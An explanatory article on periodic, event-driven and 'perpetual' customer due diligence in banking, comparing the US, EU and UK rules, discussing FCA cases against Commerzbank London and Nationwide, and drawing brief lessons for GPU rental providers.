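# Perpetual and event-driven customer due diligence in banking: the evidence and its lessons for GPU rental

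## Why banks re-check customers after the account is open

Customer due diligence (CDD) means identifying a bank's customer, understanding what the account is for, and keeping that knowledge current. Bankers usually call the identity and background checks within it "know your customer", or KYC. CDD is meant to keep criminals from moving money through the bank and to give staff some idea of what activity is normal for each customer. Most of the identifying happens once, when the account opens, but the updating continues for as long as the customer stays, because people sell companies, firms change trade, and a quiet account can start handling many payments years after anyone last read the paperwork.

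Banks have traditionally relied on periodic review, which means re-checking a customer's file on a date fixed in advance, often one, three or five years out depending on how risky the customer looks. The alternative is event-driven review, which starts when something changes about the customer, its owners or its activity. Such a change is called a trigger event. Many banks now combine the two, as Deloitte's *The continuous Know Your Customer (KYC) journey* (2024) describes, within the limits of each country's law.

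### What the customer file holds

A bank's file on a company begins with the company's legal name, address and registration details. These go out of date when it moves office, changes its name or lets its registration lapse.

Banks also identify a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. In the United States, FinCEN (2026), the Treasury bureau that writes the customer due diligence rule, counts everyone who holds 25% or more of the equity, directly or through other companies, plus one person with significant responsibility for running the business. That gives between one and five people per customer. The list becomes wrong when one of the owners sells, the chief executive leaves, or a 20% shareholder buys another 10%. It can also become wrong without any change in the customer's own share register, if somebody buys its parent company.

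The file also records the purpose of the account and the activity the bank should expect. *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026), guidance from the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, lists typical contents: the reason for the relationship, the size of the customer's assets or transactions, and how regular the dealings will be. For riskier customers, the US examiners' manual suggests that banks ask for much more, such as financial statements, the main trading area, expected payment volumes, and major customers and suppliers. These suggestions are in the chapter that contains *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* (BSA stands for Bank Secrecy Act), from the FFIEC, the council that sets common examination standards for US banks.

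Expected activity is a forecast, usually made by the customer. A young company can outgrow it within months for legitimate reasons. For low-risk customers, the bank may have almost no forecast, because the FFIEC allows it to infer the account's purpose from the type of customer and account without asking further questions.

The last item is the risk tier, such as high, medium or low, which determines how closely the bank watches the customer. Staff or software assign it based on the other items, the products the customer uses and the places where it does business, so it becomes outdated when any of these changes. It can also become outdated without any change by the customer, if conditions worsen in a country where the customer trades.

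The bank uses all this to form a customer risk profile, which describes what it expects of the customer. FinCEN describes the profile as a baseline that can include, for example, the typical number of deposits in a month. FFIEC lists the time since the bank last gathered its information among the reasons for a review, but sets no age at which information becomes too old.

### One company over three years

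Alder Bay Furniture, an invented company, opens an account at a US bank. Ana Ruiz owns 60% and runs the business; Ben Cole owns 40%. They tell the bank that the company imports wooden furniture from Vietnam, sells it to shops in Ohio, expects to take in about $80,000 a month, and will wire money to two suppliers. The bank verifies both owners, finds neither on a sanctions list, puts the company in the medium-risk tier, and schedules a review for month 36.

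In month 8 Ruiz sells her 60% to a holding company whose only shareholder, Paul Denner, lives abroad. She stays on as a salaried manager, so the bank's staff still deal with her. In month 14 the company begins trading second-hand phones. In month 20 incoming payments jump to $900,000 a month, and most of the money leaves within days for countries that do not appear in the file.

| Change | Signup check | Periodic review, month 36 | Event-driven review |
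|---|---|---|---|
| New majority owner, month 8 | Cannot notice it | 28 months late, if the reviewer asks who owns the company | Within days if the bank has a source that reports the sale; otherwise only when something else raises the question |
| New line of business, month 14 | Cannot notice it | 22 months late | Possibly when payments to phone dealers start; possibly not until the jump |
| Jump in payments, month 20 | Cannot notice it | Compared with the old forecast 16 months late | Within weeks, if an alert about the payments starts a review |

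The signup check worked. Everything in the file was true at the time, and no check in month 0, however careful, would have found Denner.

The periodic review is a little less reliable than the table suggests. US banks don't have to ask about ownership again at every routine review. FinCEN leaves that to their discretion unless they have a specific concern about risk. A reviewer who only confirms the address and renews the documents could leave Ruiz in the file as majority owner after month 36. Even if the reviewer asks about ownership, the bank will mostly depend on the company's answer, which it may accept unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on it.

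Event-driven review is best at catching the payments and worst at catching the sale, even though the sale came first and is arguably what the bank would most want to know about. Payments pass through the bank's own systems, but shares change hands elsewhere, so the bank learns of a sale only from a registry, a data vendor, a news report or the customer. Customers sometimes reveal a sale by accident. If Denner had asked to become a signatory on the account in month 9, the request would have given the bank a reason to ask who he was, and Deloitte recommends that banks use such routine contacts to confirm the information they hold. Denner has no need to ask, so in this story the bank probably learns about him in month 20 or 21, when an analyst looks into why a furniture importer's turnover is eleven times its forecast.

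Once a review starts, it can be narrow. Under the US rule, the bank has to update only what has changed, and FinCEN accepts that a telephone call may be enough to confirm an existing owner's new address. A new owner requires more work. The bank has to identify Denner, have the company certify the information and verify his identity. It should also check whether the company still belongs in the medium tier.

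### Transaction monitoring, sanctions screening and refreshing the file

A bank that reviews its files every three years still watches its customers' payments and checks their names against lists continuously between reviews. People who hear that a bank "monitors" its customers can easily mistake this for keeping the file up to date.

Banks use **transaction monitoring** to look for unusual payments. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, defines it in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* (2024) as a process that takes place after the transactions have gone through. Software or staff check single payments and flows of payments, and pass anything that seems odd to an analyst. The analyst may close the alert, or the bank may send the authorities a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report of suspected crime.

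The Wolfsberg Group's *Sanctions Screening Guidance* (2019) describes **sanctions screening** as the comparison of one string of text with another. In customer screening, a bank checks the names in its records against sanctions lists. In transaction screening, it checks the parties to a payment against the lists. For cross-border payments, banks commonly do this before the money moves, whereas transaction monitoring comes afterwards. A hit alone doesn't prove a match, because many people can share a name and a name can be spelled in many ways. An analyst needs a date of birth or an address to tell a true match from a false one.

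**Refreshing the file** means checking whether the bank's information about the customer is still accurate. A payment alert or a name match can prompt this check, but neither is enough to complete it.

Payment activity can lead fairly directly to a customer review. FFIEC calls activity that does not fit the bank's understanding of the customer a common sign that the risk profile has materially changed. Its reasons for reviewing a relationship include unexplained changes in account activity and red flags from monitoring. At Alder Bay, the alert in month 20 is about payments, but the answer to it involves phones and Denner, and both belong in the file.

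Screening can lead to a review in several ways. A government may add an existing owner to a sanctions list. An owner may take public office, and the Basel Committee expects banks to screen their customers periodically for foreign politically exposed persons (people in prominent public positions) and to examine those they find more closely. An analyst may also discover that a customer's file is too incomplete or out of date to rule out a possible match. Other triggers, such as a subpoena or negative press coverage, come from neither activity.

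Monitoring and screening also depend on the customer file, so both suffer when it is out of date. Monitoring compares a customer's transactions with the expected activity on file, and customer screening can check only the names recorded there. From month 8 onwards, Alder Bay's bank may screen its customer list every night, but for this company it will still be checking Ruiz and Cole. If a government sanctions Denner in month 12, customer screening will produce no match because his name is not in the bank's records. Transaction screening might still catch him, but only if his name appears in a payment. The Basel Committee asks banks to screen again when a customer acquires a new beneficial owner, which is sensible but doesn't help a bank that is unaware of the sale.

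Banks may not connect these activities well. Deloitte reports that most institutions keep transaction monitoring and KYC separate, and that the people who design monitoring models typically leave out information from file refreshes, such as a revised figure for expected activity. This is a consultancy's impression, given without survey figures. If it is roughly right, an analyst at a bank like Alder Bay's could investigate the payments in month 20, file a SAR and close the case, while the customer file continued to name Ruiz as majority owner until month 36. The Wolfsberg Group suggests that a thorough investigation of an alert could justify postponing the next periodic review, and that a recent review could lower the priority of an alert.

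### What "perpetual KYC" means in practice

Most banks and vendors that use the term "perpetual KYC" mean automated, continuous monitoring of customer data that replaces most periodic reviews. This definition is vague about which periodic reviews remain and what counts as monitoring.

The Wolfsberg Group's *Guidance on Digital Customer Lifecycle Risk Management* (2022) gives the most detailed version. The bank breaks each broad risk factor into data points and links each one to a source that could reveal a change. It then sets a threshold for how much change matters and decides what should happen when the data cross it. In the group's example, the factor is country of residence and the source is the IP address of the customer's device. If the device spends a long time abroad, the system queries a government database. If the database confirms that the customer is no longer resident, the system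 updates the risk profile without anyone contacting the customer. If the evidence is weaker, the bank may have to contact them.

For a company like Alder Bay, the same design would check ownership against a company registry and expected activity against monthly payment totals. Its reliability depends on its data sources. The Wolfsberg Group points out that a customer can switch off location sharing or use a virtual private network, and Deloitte finds that public data is especially scarce for wealthy individuals and their personal investment companies.

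Romeo (2025) collects several other uses of the label in *Always-On Compliance*, an article for the Global Association of Risk Professionals, without quite remarking on how different they are. The fintech commentator Chris Skinner uses it to mean constant authentication, which checks that the person on a call is not a deepfake. Such a system would have confirmed Ana Ruiz's identity every day but missed the sale. An expert at the anti-fraud firm Feedzai uses it to mean monitoring KYC data and starting a review when risk changes significantly. The label is also applied to automated workflow, though software that moves documents along faster may not detect any change in the customer.

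Specialists define perpetual KYC differently. Deloitte treats continuous, perpetual and event-driven KYC as names for one approach, which may replace periodic review "in part or in whole". The Wolfsberg Group lists periodic, event-driven and perpetual review as if they were separate processes. With definitions this loose, a bank could keep its old review queue, let a few alerts move customers up it, and call the result perpetual KYC. The change is real if the bank can say which data it watches, what changes in the data start a review, and which scheduled reviews it has stopped doing as a result.

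Few large banks could stop all periodic reviews. Don Johnson of the consultancy EY told Romeo that global banks cannot rely entirely on perpetual KYC, because some jurisdictions require periodic reviews and reliable sources of triggers are not widespread.

### The same question in GPU rental

A GPU rental provider, which sells remote use of AI chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs), can also check a customer at signup. If Alder Bay had rented chips instead of opening a bank account, the provider could have verified Ruiz and Cole on the first day without learning anything about Denner or anyone he later gave the password to. A bank sees the payments that pass through its accounts, but most GPU rental providers see little of a customer after signup. They would have to find out which changes they can notice before building reviews around them.

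## What the rules require: review dates, events or both

Alder Bay's bank chose month 36 for its review. US law didn't require that date, and a bank in London could also have chosen its own. From July 2027, banks in the European Union will have less freedom, because EU law will limit how long any customer's file may go without an update. The US, UK and EU all require banks to act on relevant changes they learn about, but they differ on what a bank must do when it hasn't learned of any.

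### The FATF standard

Most national rules on CDD follow the Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. FATF adopted the present set in February 2012 and has amended it since, including in February 2025 (FATF, 2012). FATF has no direct authority over banks. Governments write the Recommendations into their own law, which is why the text often uses phrases like "should be required to".

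Under FATF's *Recommendation 10*, banks should apply CDD to existing customers "on the basis of materiality and risk" and "at appropriate times", but no fixed interval is set. The Interpretive Note, FATF's official explanation of the Recommendation, is a little firmer: banks must ensure that customer information is "kept up-to-date and relevant by undertaking reviews of existing records", particularly for higher-risk customers. This wording suggests that banks should sometimes check their records without waiting for news of a change. But FATF doesn't specify what should trigger a review, so it could be a date or an event.

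The Note also covers how often banks should update customer identification data. Its examples of stricter measures for higher-risk customers include updating the data more regularly. Its examples of simplified measures for lower-risk customers include "reducing the frequency of customer identification updates". A bank can't use simplified measures for a customer it suspects of money laundering.

Banks don't have to identify a customer again for every transaction. They may rely on the checks they have already done unless they come to doubt them. FATF's examples of reasons for doubt are a suspicion of money laundering and a material change in how the customer uses the account. This duty to check again is event-driven, and it applies in addition to the more general duty to review records.

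FATF's 2014 guidance for banks, *Guidance for a Risk-Based Approach: The Banking Sector*, treats noticing changes in a customer's profile and updating it as part of monitoring. Updating the profile may mean repeating some of the CDD. The guidance doesn't require monitoring to be electronic, though electronic monitoring may be the only realistic option for a bank with very large volumes of payments.

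The 2025 amendments concern proportionality. Under the older wording of FATF's *Recommendation 1*, countries "may decide to allow simplified measures" where they have identified lower risk. Since February 2025, they "should allow and encourage" such measures. A government that makes banks apply the same measures to a village bakery as to a shell company is now further from the standard. The change supports longer gaps between updates for low-risk customers, but it doesn't favour event-driven reviews over scheduled ones.

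### The US rule: no schedule, but a duty to notice

FinCEN's 2016 rule, which banks had to follow from May 2018, made them identify the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts. It separately added ongoing due diligence to the required parts of a bank's anti-money-laundering programme, alongside internal controls, independent testing, a compliance officer and staff training.

Under the US rule issued by FinCEN, ongoing due diligence means understanding the nature and purpose of each customer relationship, monitoring for suspicious transactions and, "on a risk basis", maintaining and updating customer information. In the preamble, which explains the rule, FinCEN wrote that what banks already did to report suspicious activity should satisfy the monitoring and updating requirement. By that account, the rule formalized existing practice, and most banks did not need a new system.

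A bank uses the customer risk profile to meet its duty to update customer information as well as to report suspicious activity. If activity differs from what the bank would expect given the account's original purpose, monitoring may show that the bank needs to update the file, including the list of owners where appropriate. Alder Bay's jump in payments is relevant to both duties because the payments may be suspicious and the forecast is out of date either way.

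A bank that holds little information about a customer has less to compare later activity against. FinCEN does not categorically require banks to collect expected-activity figures from every customer or to search the news for every customer's name. Two banks can therefore both comply with the rule while one has far more ways to notice that something has changed.

FinCEN reissued its answers to banks' questions about the rule in May 2026, combining sets from 2016, 2018 and 2020. Under these answers, banks have "no categorical requirement" to update customer information "on a continuous or periodic schedule". A periodic review does not in itself trigger an ownership check, so Alder Bay's reviewer could skip the question. The obligation arises when a bank learns, during normal monitoring, of information relevant to a customer's risk, such as a possible change of owner. The bank must then update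 what has changed and, if the information bears on risk, reconsider the customer's risk profile.

A bank can't quite avoid the duty to update customer information by not looking for changes. FinCEN also expects every bank to have procedures for deciding "whether and when" to update information, and a bank that monitored nothing would fail the monitoring requirement itself. But how often a bank must update still depends heavily on the quality of its monitoring, because a bank that learns of few changes will have few updates to make.

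FinCEN did not make banks go back and identify the owners of companies whose accounts predated May 2018, because many commenters on its proposal thought this would be extremely burdensome. A bank must collect ownership information for such an account only if it finds signs of a possible change of owner during monitoring. It may therefore still have no beneficial owner on record for a company that opened an account in 2015 and has behaved predictably since.

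### The order of February 2026

Until this year US banks also had to identify and verify a company's owners every time the company opened another account. In the rule's preamble, FinCEN called a new account "a relatively convenient and otherwise appropriate occasion" to get current information, since the customer is already talking to the bank and filling in forms. The timing of the checks therefore depended on how often a company opened accounts. A large company might go through the check several times in a week, but the rule didn't require a repeat check for a company that never opened a second account.

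FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), an order issued on 13 February, ended this requirement. A bank must now identify and verify a company's owners on three occasions:

1. when the company first opens an account with that bank;
2. whenever the bank knows facts that would reasonably call into question the ownership information it holds;
3. whenever the bank's own risk-based procedures for ongoing due diligence call for it.

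On the third occasion, the bank may rely on its existing information if the customer confirms, orally or in writing, that it is still accurate, and the bank keeps a record of the answer. If the customer can't confirm it, or the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on it, the bank must identify and verify the owners. Banks may choose not to use the relief and keep checking at each new account. FinCEN can withdraw the relief, and says it expects to change the 2016 rule further through formal rulemaking.

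Banks had sought this relief since the rule took effect, according to Mintz's *FinCEN Eases Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements* (2026), a law firm's note. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade association, complained in 2020 about the rule's effect on institutions that routinely open several accounts for a customer on the same day. The Institute of International Bankers argued in 2022 that repeated certifications by large companies used up resources and did little to combat money laundering. FinCEN cites both. Another law firm, Mayer Brown, gave its view in the title of *More is Not Always Better* (2026). FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, said in the agency's announcement that the relief reduces needless burden "without weakening the foundational requirements" of the system.

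The criticism has been milder. Compliance Alliance's *Grand Opening, Grand Closing* observes that FinCEN now calls a former cornerstone of its own rule an unnecessary burden. Financial Services Perspectives' *FinCEN's New Exceptive Relief Order* (2026) welcomes the relief but warns banks not to treat it as an invitation to scale back their other compliance work. Davis Polk's *FinCEN streamlines CDD requirements* calls the order targeted but significant, and not a wholesale rewriting of the rules. In the order, FinCEN concedes the most useful point against it, that checking at each new account "may generate useful information" beyond what the remaining duties reveal.

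FinCEN gives no figure for how often the repeated checks turned up a new owner, and there is none in the trade associations' comments it quotes. The checks had also become lighter. Since 2018 a customer had been able to certify that its earlier information was still correct, and FinCEN had exempted some routine loan renewals and deposit rollovers altogether. By 2026 the repeated check was often a short question to the customer, which cost less than a full check but provided weaker evidence.

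The industry's case is very strong for a company that opens six accounts in one day, and much weaker for one that opens its second account four years after its first. FinCEN could have lifted the requirement only for accounts opened within a set period of the last confirmation, such as a year. That would have ended the absurd repetition but still required banks to ask after longer gaps. Suppose Alder Bay had asked for a separate payroll account in month 10, two months after Ruiz sold her shares. Under the old requirement, the bank would have had to ask who owned the company, and Ruiz could have hidden the sale only by lying. Now the bank may open the account without asking.

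The order also leaves a gap for older customers. FinCEN reasons that the bank already identified a company's owners when the company first opened an account, but the bank may not have done so if that was in 2015. Before the order, the bank would have had to identify them when the company opened a second account. On a literal reading, none of the three occasions now automatically triggers that check, although a careful bank's own procedures should.

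K&L Gates' *FinCEN Relaxes the Requirements to Identify the Beneficial Owners* describes the order as moving the compliance trigger away from new accounts. That seems right, and it means US law now depends more on banks noticing changes, or deciding for themselves that enough time has passed to ask customers again.

### EU limits and UK discretion

The EU has kept review dates and added events that trigger a review. Regulation 2024/1624 replaces much of the national law on money laundering with a single EU-wide set of rules. It entered into force on 9 July 2024, and EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1624* gives 10 July 2027 as the main date from which it applies. The European Union's *Article 26 Ongoing monitoring of the business relationship* (2024) covers updating customer files.

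Under Article 26(2), the time between updates depends on the customer's risk but may "not in any case exceed" one year for higher-risk customers, meaning those who require enhanced due diligence, and five years for everyone else. These are maximum review intervals, so a bank can review sooner. Article 26(3) adds three occasions for a review whatever the date:

- a change in the customer's relevant circumstances;
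- a legal duty to contact the customer that year, either to review ownership information or under the EU's rules on tax cooperation;
- the bank becoming aware of a relevant fact about the customer.

Banks and other financial institutions must check their customers against the EU's sanctions lists regularly and whenever the authorities add a new name.

The five-year limit applies even to low-risk customers. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) has drafted technical standards that would let firms update these customers' identification data less often than other customers'. Under AMLA's *Article 23 Customer identification data updates in low-risk situations* (2026), a firm that does so must monitor the relationship to satisfy itself that the relevant circumstances haven't changed, so it depends more on noticing events between updates.

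AMLA has also drafted guidelines on applying Article 26. The Regulation set a deadline of 10 July 2026 for the guidelines, but AMLA (2026) opened its consultation only on 3 June and closed it on 3 September. *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, a summary by the law firm CMS, gives the last quarter of this year as the expected date for the final text. The draft triggers include changes in identity, ownership or legal status, unusual behaviour or transactions, bad press, and changes in the customer's finances or business. Under the draft, firms could do a lighter periodic review of a low-risk customer who had done nothing since the last one. They would not automatically have to replace an expired identity document.

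The Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to AMLA consultation on Guidelines ongoing monitoring* (2026) welcomes a draft principle that an early review may reset the timetable for the next periodic one. This is sensible if the early review was thorough, because a second full review three months later would add little. But if an ordinary customer moves office in year 4 and the bank resets the timetable after only confirming the address by telephone, it might not ask about ownership until year 9. AMLA could prevent this by letting only a review of the whole file reset the timetable.

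In the draft, AMLA also suggests measures for firms that can see little of what their customers do. These are structured assessments of behaviour, document reviews, event-driven reviews, checks at particular stages of the relationship, and staff reports of anything odd. GPU rental providers have much the same difficulty, though these rules do not cover them.

The UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 set no maximum interval between reviews. Regulation 28, in language close to FATF's, requires firms to monitor customers by scrutinising transactions, reviewing existing records and keeping CDD information up to date. Regulation 27 requires firms to apply CDD to existing customers at appropriate times, according to risk, and when they learn that circumstances relevant to a customer's risk have changed. They must consider signs that the customer or its owner is a different person, that transactions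 no longer fit what the firm knows, or that the purpose of the relationship has changed.

HM Treasury's *Money laundering advisory notice* on high-risk countries shows how firms can respond when one event affects a whole group of customers. Firms that must apply enhanced checks to existing customers connected with such a country can spread the reviews over time, starting with the riskiest groups and considering how much information they already have.

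Alder Bay's sale in month 8 would lead to different duties under each law. The EU dates hold if the bank has made no other update since signup.

| Law | The bank hears of the sale in month 9 | Nothing reveals the sale |
|---|---|---|
| United States | It must identify and verify Denner | No deadline; the review in month 36 need not cover ownership |
| United Kingdom | It must apply due diligence again | No fixed deadline, but the bank must review its records and keep them up to date |
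| EU, ordinary customer | It must review the file and update it | Update due by month 60 |
| EU, higher-risk customer | It must review the file and update it | Update due by month 12 |

The five-year limit is not very strict on its own. For a medium-risk company, it allows two years more between reviews than the schedule Alder Bay's bank had set for itself.

### Does a calendar help?

The main argument against relying on fixed review dates is that changes can go unnoticed for a long time. If a change is equally likely at any point between two reviews, the average delay before a reviewer can find it is half the interval, which is six months for an annual review and thirty months for a five-year one. Someone using another person's company to move money could move a great deal in thirty months. Reviewers also spend much of their time on customers for whom nothing has changed.

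A bank that relies on events alone can miss many changes, such as share sales, because they produce no event it can see. It can also miss gradual growth. A company whose payments rise by 5% a month will more than triple them in two years, but software that compares each month only with the few before it may never raise an alert.

Some customer relationships produce almost no events. Vestlane, which sells compliance software to private funds, gives the example of an investor who stays for ten years while nothing observable happens between a request for capital and the final payout. A lack of recorded events could mean that nothing has changed or that the bank has no way of knowing. The draft EU allowance for lighter reviews of inactive low-risk customers makes sense for payments, since there are none to examine, but less sense for ownership, because a dormant company can still change owners.

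To illustrate what a limit adds, suppose 1,000 customers change owners, and events alert the bank to 600 of the sales after a month but never reveal the other 400.

- With events alone, the bank finds 600 quickly and keeps the wrong owner on file for 400, possibly for good.
- With five-yearly reviews alone, it can find all 1,000, after thirty months on average.
- With both, it can find all 1,000, after an average of about thirteen months.
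- If the limit is one year, that average falls to about three months.

The 600 is only illustrative, but the same reasoning applies to other numbers. Better event data shortens the typical delay, but only a deadline limits the longest possible delay. The worse the event data, the more the deadline matters.

This overstates the value of periodic reviews, because it assumes that the reviewer asks about ownership and gets a true answer. If the bank has no independent source, a periodic review is best at finding changes that customers are willing to disclose, and those may be the less dangerous ones. Asking still has some value. Honest customers who forgot to mention a sale will correct the file, and a customer who lies leaves a false statement on record, which can be useful once something else comes to light. A US bank that never asks about ownership at its periodic reviews gets neither benefit.

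Event-driven review requires a bank to monitor its customers, because it can't otherwise notice events. Privacy First (2026), a Dutch foundation, objects that the draft EU guidelines would lead to continuous monitoring of law-abiding people. It wants AMLA to cut monitoring of low-risk customers substantially, concentrate on high-risk groups and prohibit automated risk profiling. The ban would make event-driven review very hard for a large bank. But the objection to monitoring low-risk customers deserves an answer, because one short review every five years may intrude on them less than five years of automated monitoring. The EU's approach requires some of each.

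On balance, the EU has the better structure, mainly because it doesn't depend on the bank monitoring customers well. It is much less clear whether five years is the right limit.

### Has anyone ordered perpetual KYC?

Article 26(3) makes a calendar without event-driven reviews inadequate from July 2027, whatever the final guidelines contain, but a bank can meet this duty without automated, continuous monitoring. According to CMS, monitoring can be manual, automated or mixed under AMLA's draft, and having advanced technology is not in itself proof that it works. Vendors sometimes write as though regulators require perpetual KYC. Joinble's company blog post *AMLA Ongoing Monitoring* presents it as the alternative to calendar-only reviews, with regulatory reasons now added to the commercial ones. The post is right that calendar-only reviews fail AMLA's draft guideline, but it doesn't follow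 that banks need perpetual KYC, because they can add event-driven reviews without it.

FATF has not ordered perpetual KYC either. It requires governments to make banks keep information current, and leaves them to choose between dates, events and a mixture. FinCEN comes closest to contradicting the claim that regulators require perpetual KYC, because it says there is no categorical requirement to update customer information on a continuous or periodic schedule. A US bank may adopt perpetual KYC, and the February order gives it more room to do so, but that would be a business decision.

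In the EU, a bank that adopted perpetual KYC and abolished every review deadline would break the law. It might still be able to do without periodic questionnaires. CMS reports that the draft lets firms update files from official registers, data vendors and other reliable sources as well as from customers. An automated system could therefore probably meet the five-year limit, provided the bank can show when it last updated each customer's file and what it checked, even for customers who triggered no events.

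## Setting review dates and choosing trigger events

Even in the EU, the law leaves most of the design of customer reviews to the bank. The bank decides how risky each customer is, how long a file can go without review, which changes should trigger a review and who should look at them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises UK banks' anti-money-laundering controls, has fined three firms over failures in such designs. In each case, a fairly cheap test would probably have exposed the fault years earlier.

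### Scoring customers into tiers

Banks often assign risk tiers using a points system. The bank gives each customer points for factors such as line of business, countries, products and ownership, and adds them up. It then uses cut-offs to convert the total into a tier.

Suppose Alder Bay's bank gives it one point for its trade, two for buying abroad, two for using international wires and none for its ownership, since two named people own it directly. The total of five falls in the medium tier, which runs from four to seven. A foreign owner behind a holding company would add three points and move Alder Bay to the high tier. Its score should therefore be eight from month 8, but the bank will keep it at five until somebody tells the bank about Denner.

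The points and cut-offs are judgements, and they affect the workload as well as the risk. If the high tier had started at five points, Alder Bay would have been in it from the first day and, with annual reviews, would have had its first review in month 12.

Staff can also overrule the score. At the London branch of the German bank Commerzbank, they manually lowered clients' risk ratings 159 times between 2012 and 2017, according to a summary of the FCA's case by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The branch had no written policy against this until October 2015, so not every case broke a rule. But a lower rating usually means a later review, which gives a busy team a reason to prefer it. A bank should at least record who lowered each rating and why, and have somebody outside the sales team approve the change.

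The FCA fined Nationwide Building Society, a UK lender owned by its members, £44,078,500 in December 2025 for more basic weaknesses between October 2016 and July 2021. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), Nationwide began this period with hardly any risk scoring. It treated customers as standard risk unless they fell into a few categories, such as people with a charge or conviction for financial crime. A proper scoring system was not fully running until early 2019, and even then it was missing 44,957 accounts, partly because the systems that supplied it held different numbers of records.

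From July 2019 Nationwide asked only new customers and existing customers who wanted another product for more information. These customers made up about 5% of the customer base that year, and Nationwide did not use their extra answers in its risk scoring until April 2021. In October 2020 it had just over 2,000 high-risk customers out of about 18 million, or one in 9,000, which its consultants called "exceptionally low". An improved scoring tool later flagged more than 18,000 others as potentially high risk. After reviewing them, Nationwide confirmed some as high risk and moved many others from standard to medium risk.

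The failure here was in the first step, assigning the tier. The simplest test would have been to count how many customers were in the standard tier because of a score and how many were there by default. Nationwide could also have sampled accounts where trouble was likely. In October 2016 its internal auditors reported 2,762 personal accounts that received between 40 and 2,700 payments a month, when the average customer received four. Analysts could have scored a hundred of those by hand and compared the results with the tiers on file. A random sample would have worked less well, because if 18,000 customers in 18 million deserve a closer look, a random thousand will contain about one of them.

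### Review intervals and how backlogs form

After sorting customers into risk tiers, the bank sets a review interval for each tier. The usual interval is one year for high-risk customers, three for medium and five for low, though Deloitte reports a range from six months for some very high-risk customers to more than five years for low-risk consumers. The 1-3-5 cycle is a convention that Deloitte says the industry generally accepts, but Deloitte offers no evidence that three years suits a medium-risk customer better than two or four.

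The intervals determine how many reviews a bank must complete each year. A hypothetical bank might have 10,000 corporate customers, of whom 500 are high risk, 2,500 medium and 7,000 low. If it reviews them on the customary cycle of one, three and five years respectively, it must complete 500 + 833 + 1,400 reviews a year, or about 2,733. If its staff can finish only 2,500, the backlog grows by about 233 a year even if nobody makes a bad decision, and it passes 900 in the fourth year.

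Other things can add to the backlog quickly. If the bank takes on 3,000 low-risk customers in one year, their first reviews all fall due together five years later. If better risk scoring moves 500 customers from the low tier to the high one, the bank has 400 more reviews to do each year. Reviewers also repeat some work. *The long road to achieving true perpetual KYC*, a blog post by the compliance firm AML RightSource, says that banks often keep the results of one review as paper with handwritten notes, so the next reviewer has to start over.

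AML RightSource also claims that banks "hardly ever complete" their three- and five-year review cycles, though they usually finish the annual reviews of high-risk customers. The post gives no figures and its publisher has a commercial interest, but one would expect this pattern from a short-staffed team that reviews the riskiest files first.

Commerzbank London's systems could automatically stop a client from trading once its review was overdue. In 2012 senior compliance managers switched this function off because so many reviews were overdue. The branch restored it in 2016 after an internal audit, but managers then created an "Expiry Exceptions List" of clients who could keep trading despite overdue reviews. The law firm TLT notes that the compliance team had no set procedure for approving, recording or monitoring extensions.

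The FCA fined the branch £37,805,400 in June 2020. It said that 1,772 clients were overdue for review on 1 March 2017, and that the exceptions process had become "out of control" by the end of 2016. Steptoe, another law firm, gives 2,226 overdue clients for February 2017, and Paul, Weiss gives the same figure for the number on the exceptions list. The FCA's figure is for a date only shortly afterwards, so the two counts may cover slightly different groups. One high-risk client whose review was almost five years late made 16 transactions, which earned the bank nearly £275,000.

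Understaffing was a large part of the cause. Macfarlanes' *AML enforcement* describes a compliance team that started with three full-time staff. Paul, Weiss reports that it had three in 2016 and 43 by 2017. But the internal auditors also blamed poor coordination between the sales staff and the team that handled client files, slow communication with other branches, and a decision not to rely on the wider group's checks for certain clients, not all of which more staff would have fixed. Even after a special project to review everyone on the exceptions list, 33 clients were still waiting in 2019.

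The intervals may have been reasonable, but their enforcement failed, and switching off the block also removed much of the pressure to clear the backlog. A weekly count of overdue clients who had traded since their due date would have shown this failure in 2012. The branch could also have tested for this by entering a dummy client with an expired review into the system and trying to place a trade for that client. Senior managers received reports, but these did not clearly show how many clients were on the exceptions list or that those clients could still trade.

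The bank later re-examined more than five million transactions and found no financial crime. That counts in the bank's favour, but it doesn't show that the overdue files were accurate.

### Where trigger events come from

A bank that wants to hear about changes between reviews needs sources that report them. Each source covers some changes and misses others.

| Source | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
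|---|---|---|
| The bank's own records | A new address, signatory or product; a staff member's report of suspicion | Changes the customer has no reason to mention |
| Company registries | New directors, a new name, dissolution, sometimes new owners | Owners behind foreign companies; recent changes not yet filed |
| Sanctions and other watchlists | A new listing of the customer or a known owner | Anyone whose name is not in the file |
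| News and court records | Arrests, lawsuits, insolvency, takeovers | Small private firms that nobody writes about |
| Payments | Activity outside the baseline | Changes that leave payments as they were |

The FCA says firms must choose their own triggers. It gives two common types: requests from the customer, such as an application for another account, and warnings from the firm's other controls, such as transaction monitoring. Both come from inside the bank, so neither was likely to reveal Alder Bay's sale in month 8.

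Company registries are the obvious source to add. *Is Perpetual KYC Delivering?*, an article by the software vendor NICE Actimize and the consultancy Avyse Partners, reports that some firms now monitor registries automatically and so act sooner on certain changes. It doesn't say how many firms do this or how much sooner they act. Customers are a weak source because, according to AML RightSource, most don't tell their bank when their circumstances change.

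Triggers based on payments need more design than the others, because someone has to decide how unusual a payment must be to prompt a review. Nationwide's policy required staff to update a file after transactions that were significant in value and exceeded typical activity. Staff can apply that wording case by case, but software needs a numerical threshold and a baseline to compare payments with.

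Nationwide's monitoring software applied the same thresholds to every personal customer outside the high-risk tier and didn't use the income that customers had declared. One customer with a stated income of £37,500 a year received two payments of £40,000 and one of £50,000, and none of them raised an alert. The FCA had asked about this customer because other authorities were investigating the person for investment fraud. Nationwide then considered lowering its thresholds for everyone but decided against it, partly because of the false alarms this would cause. It was also considering comparing each customer's payments with their declared income, which is a better idea provided the declared income is roughly true.

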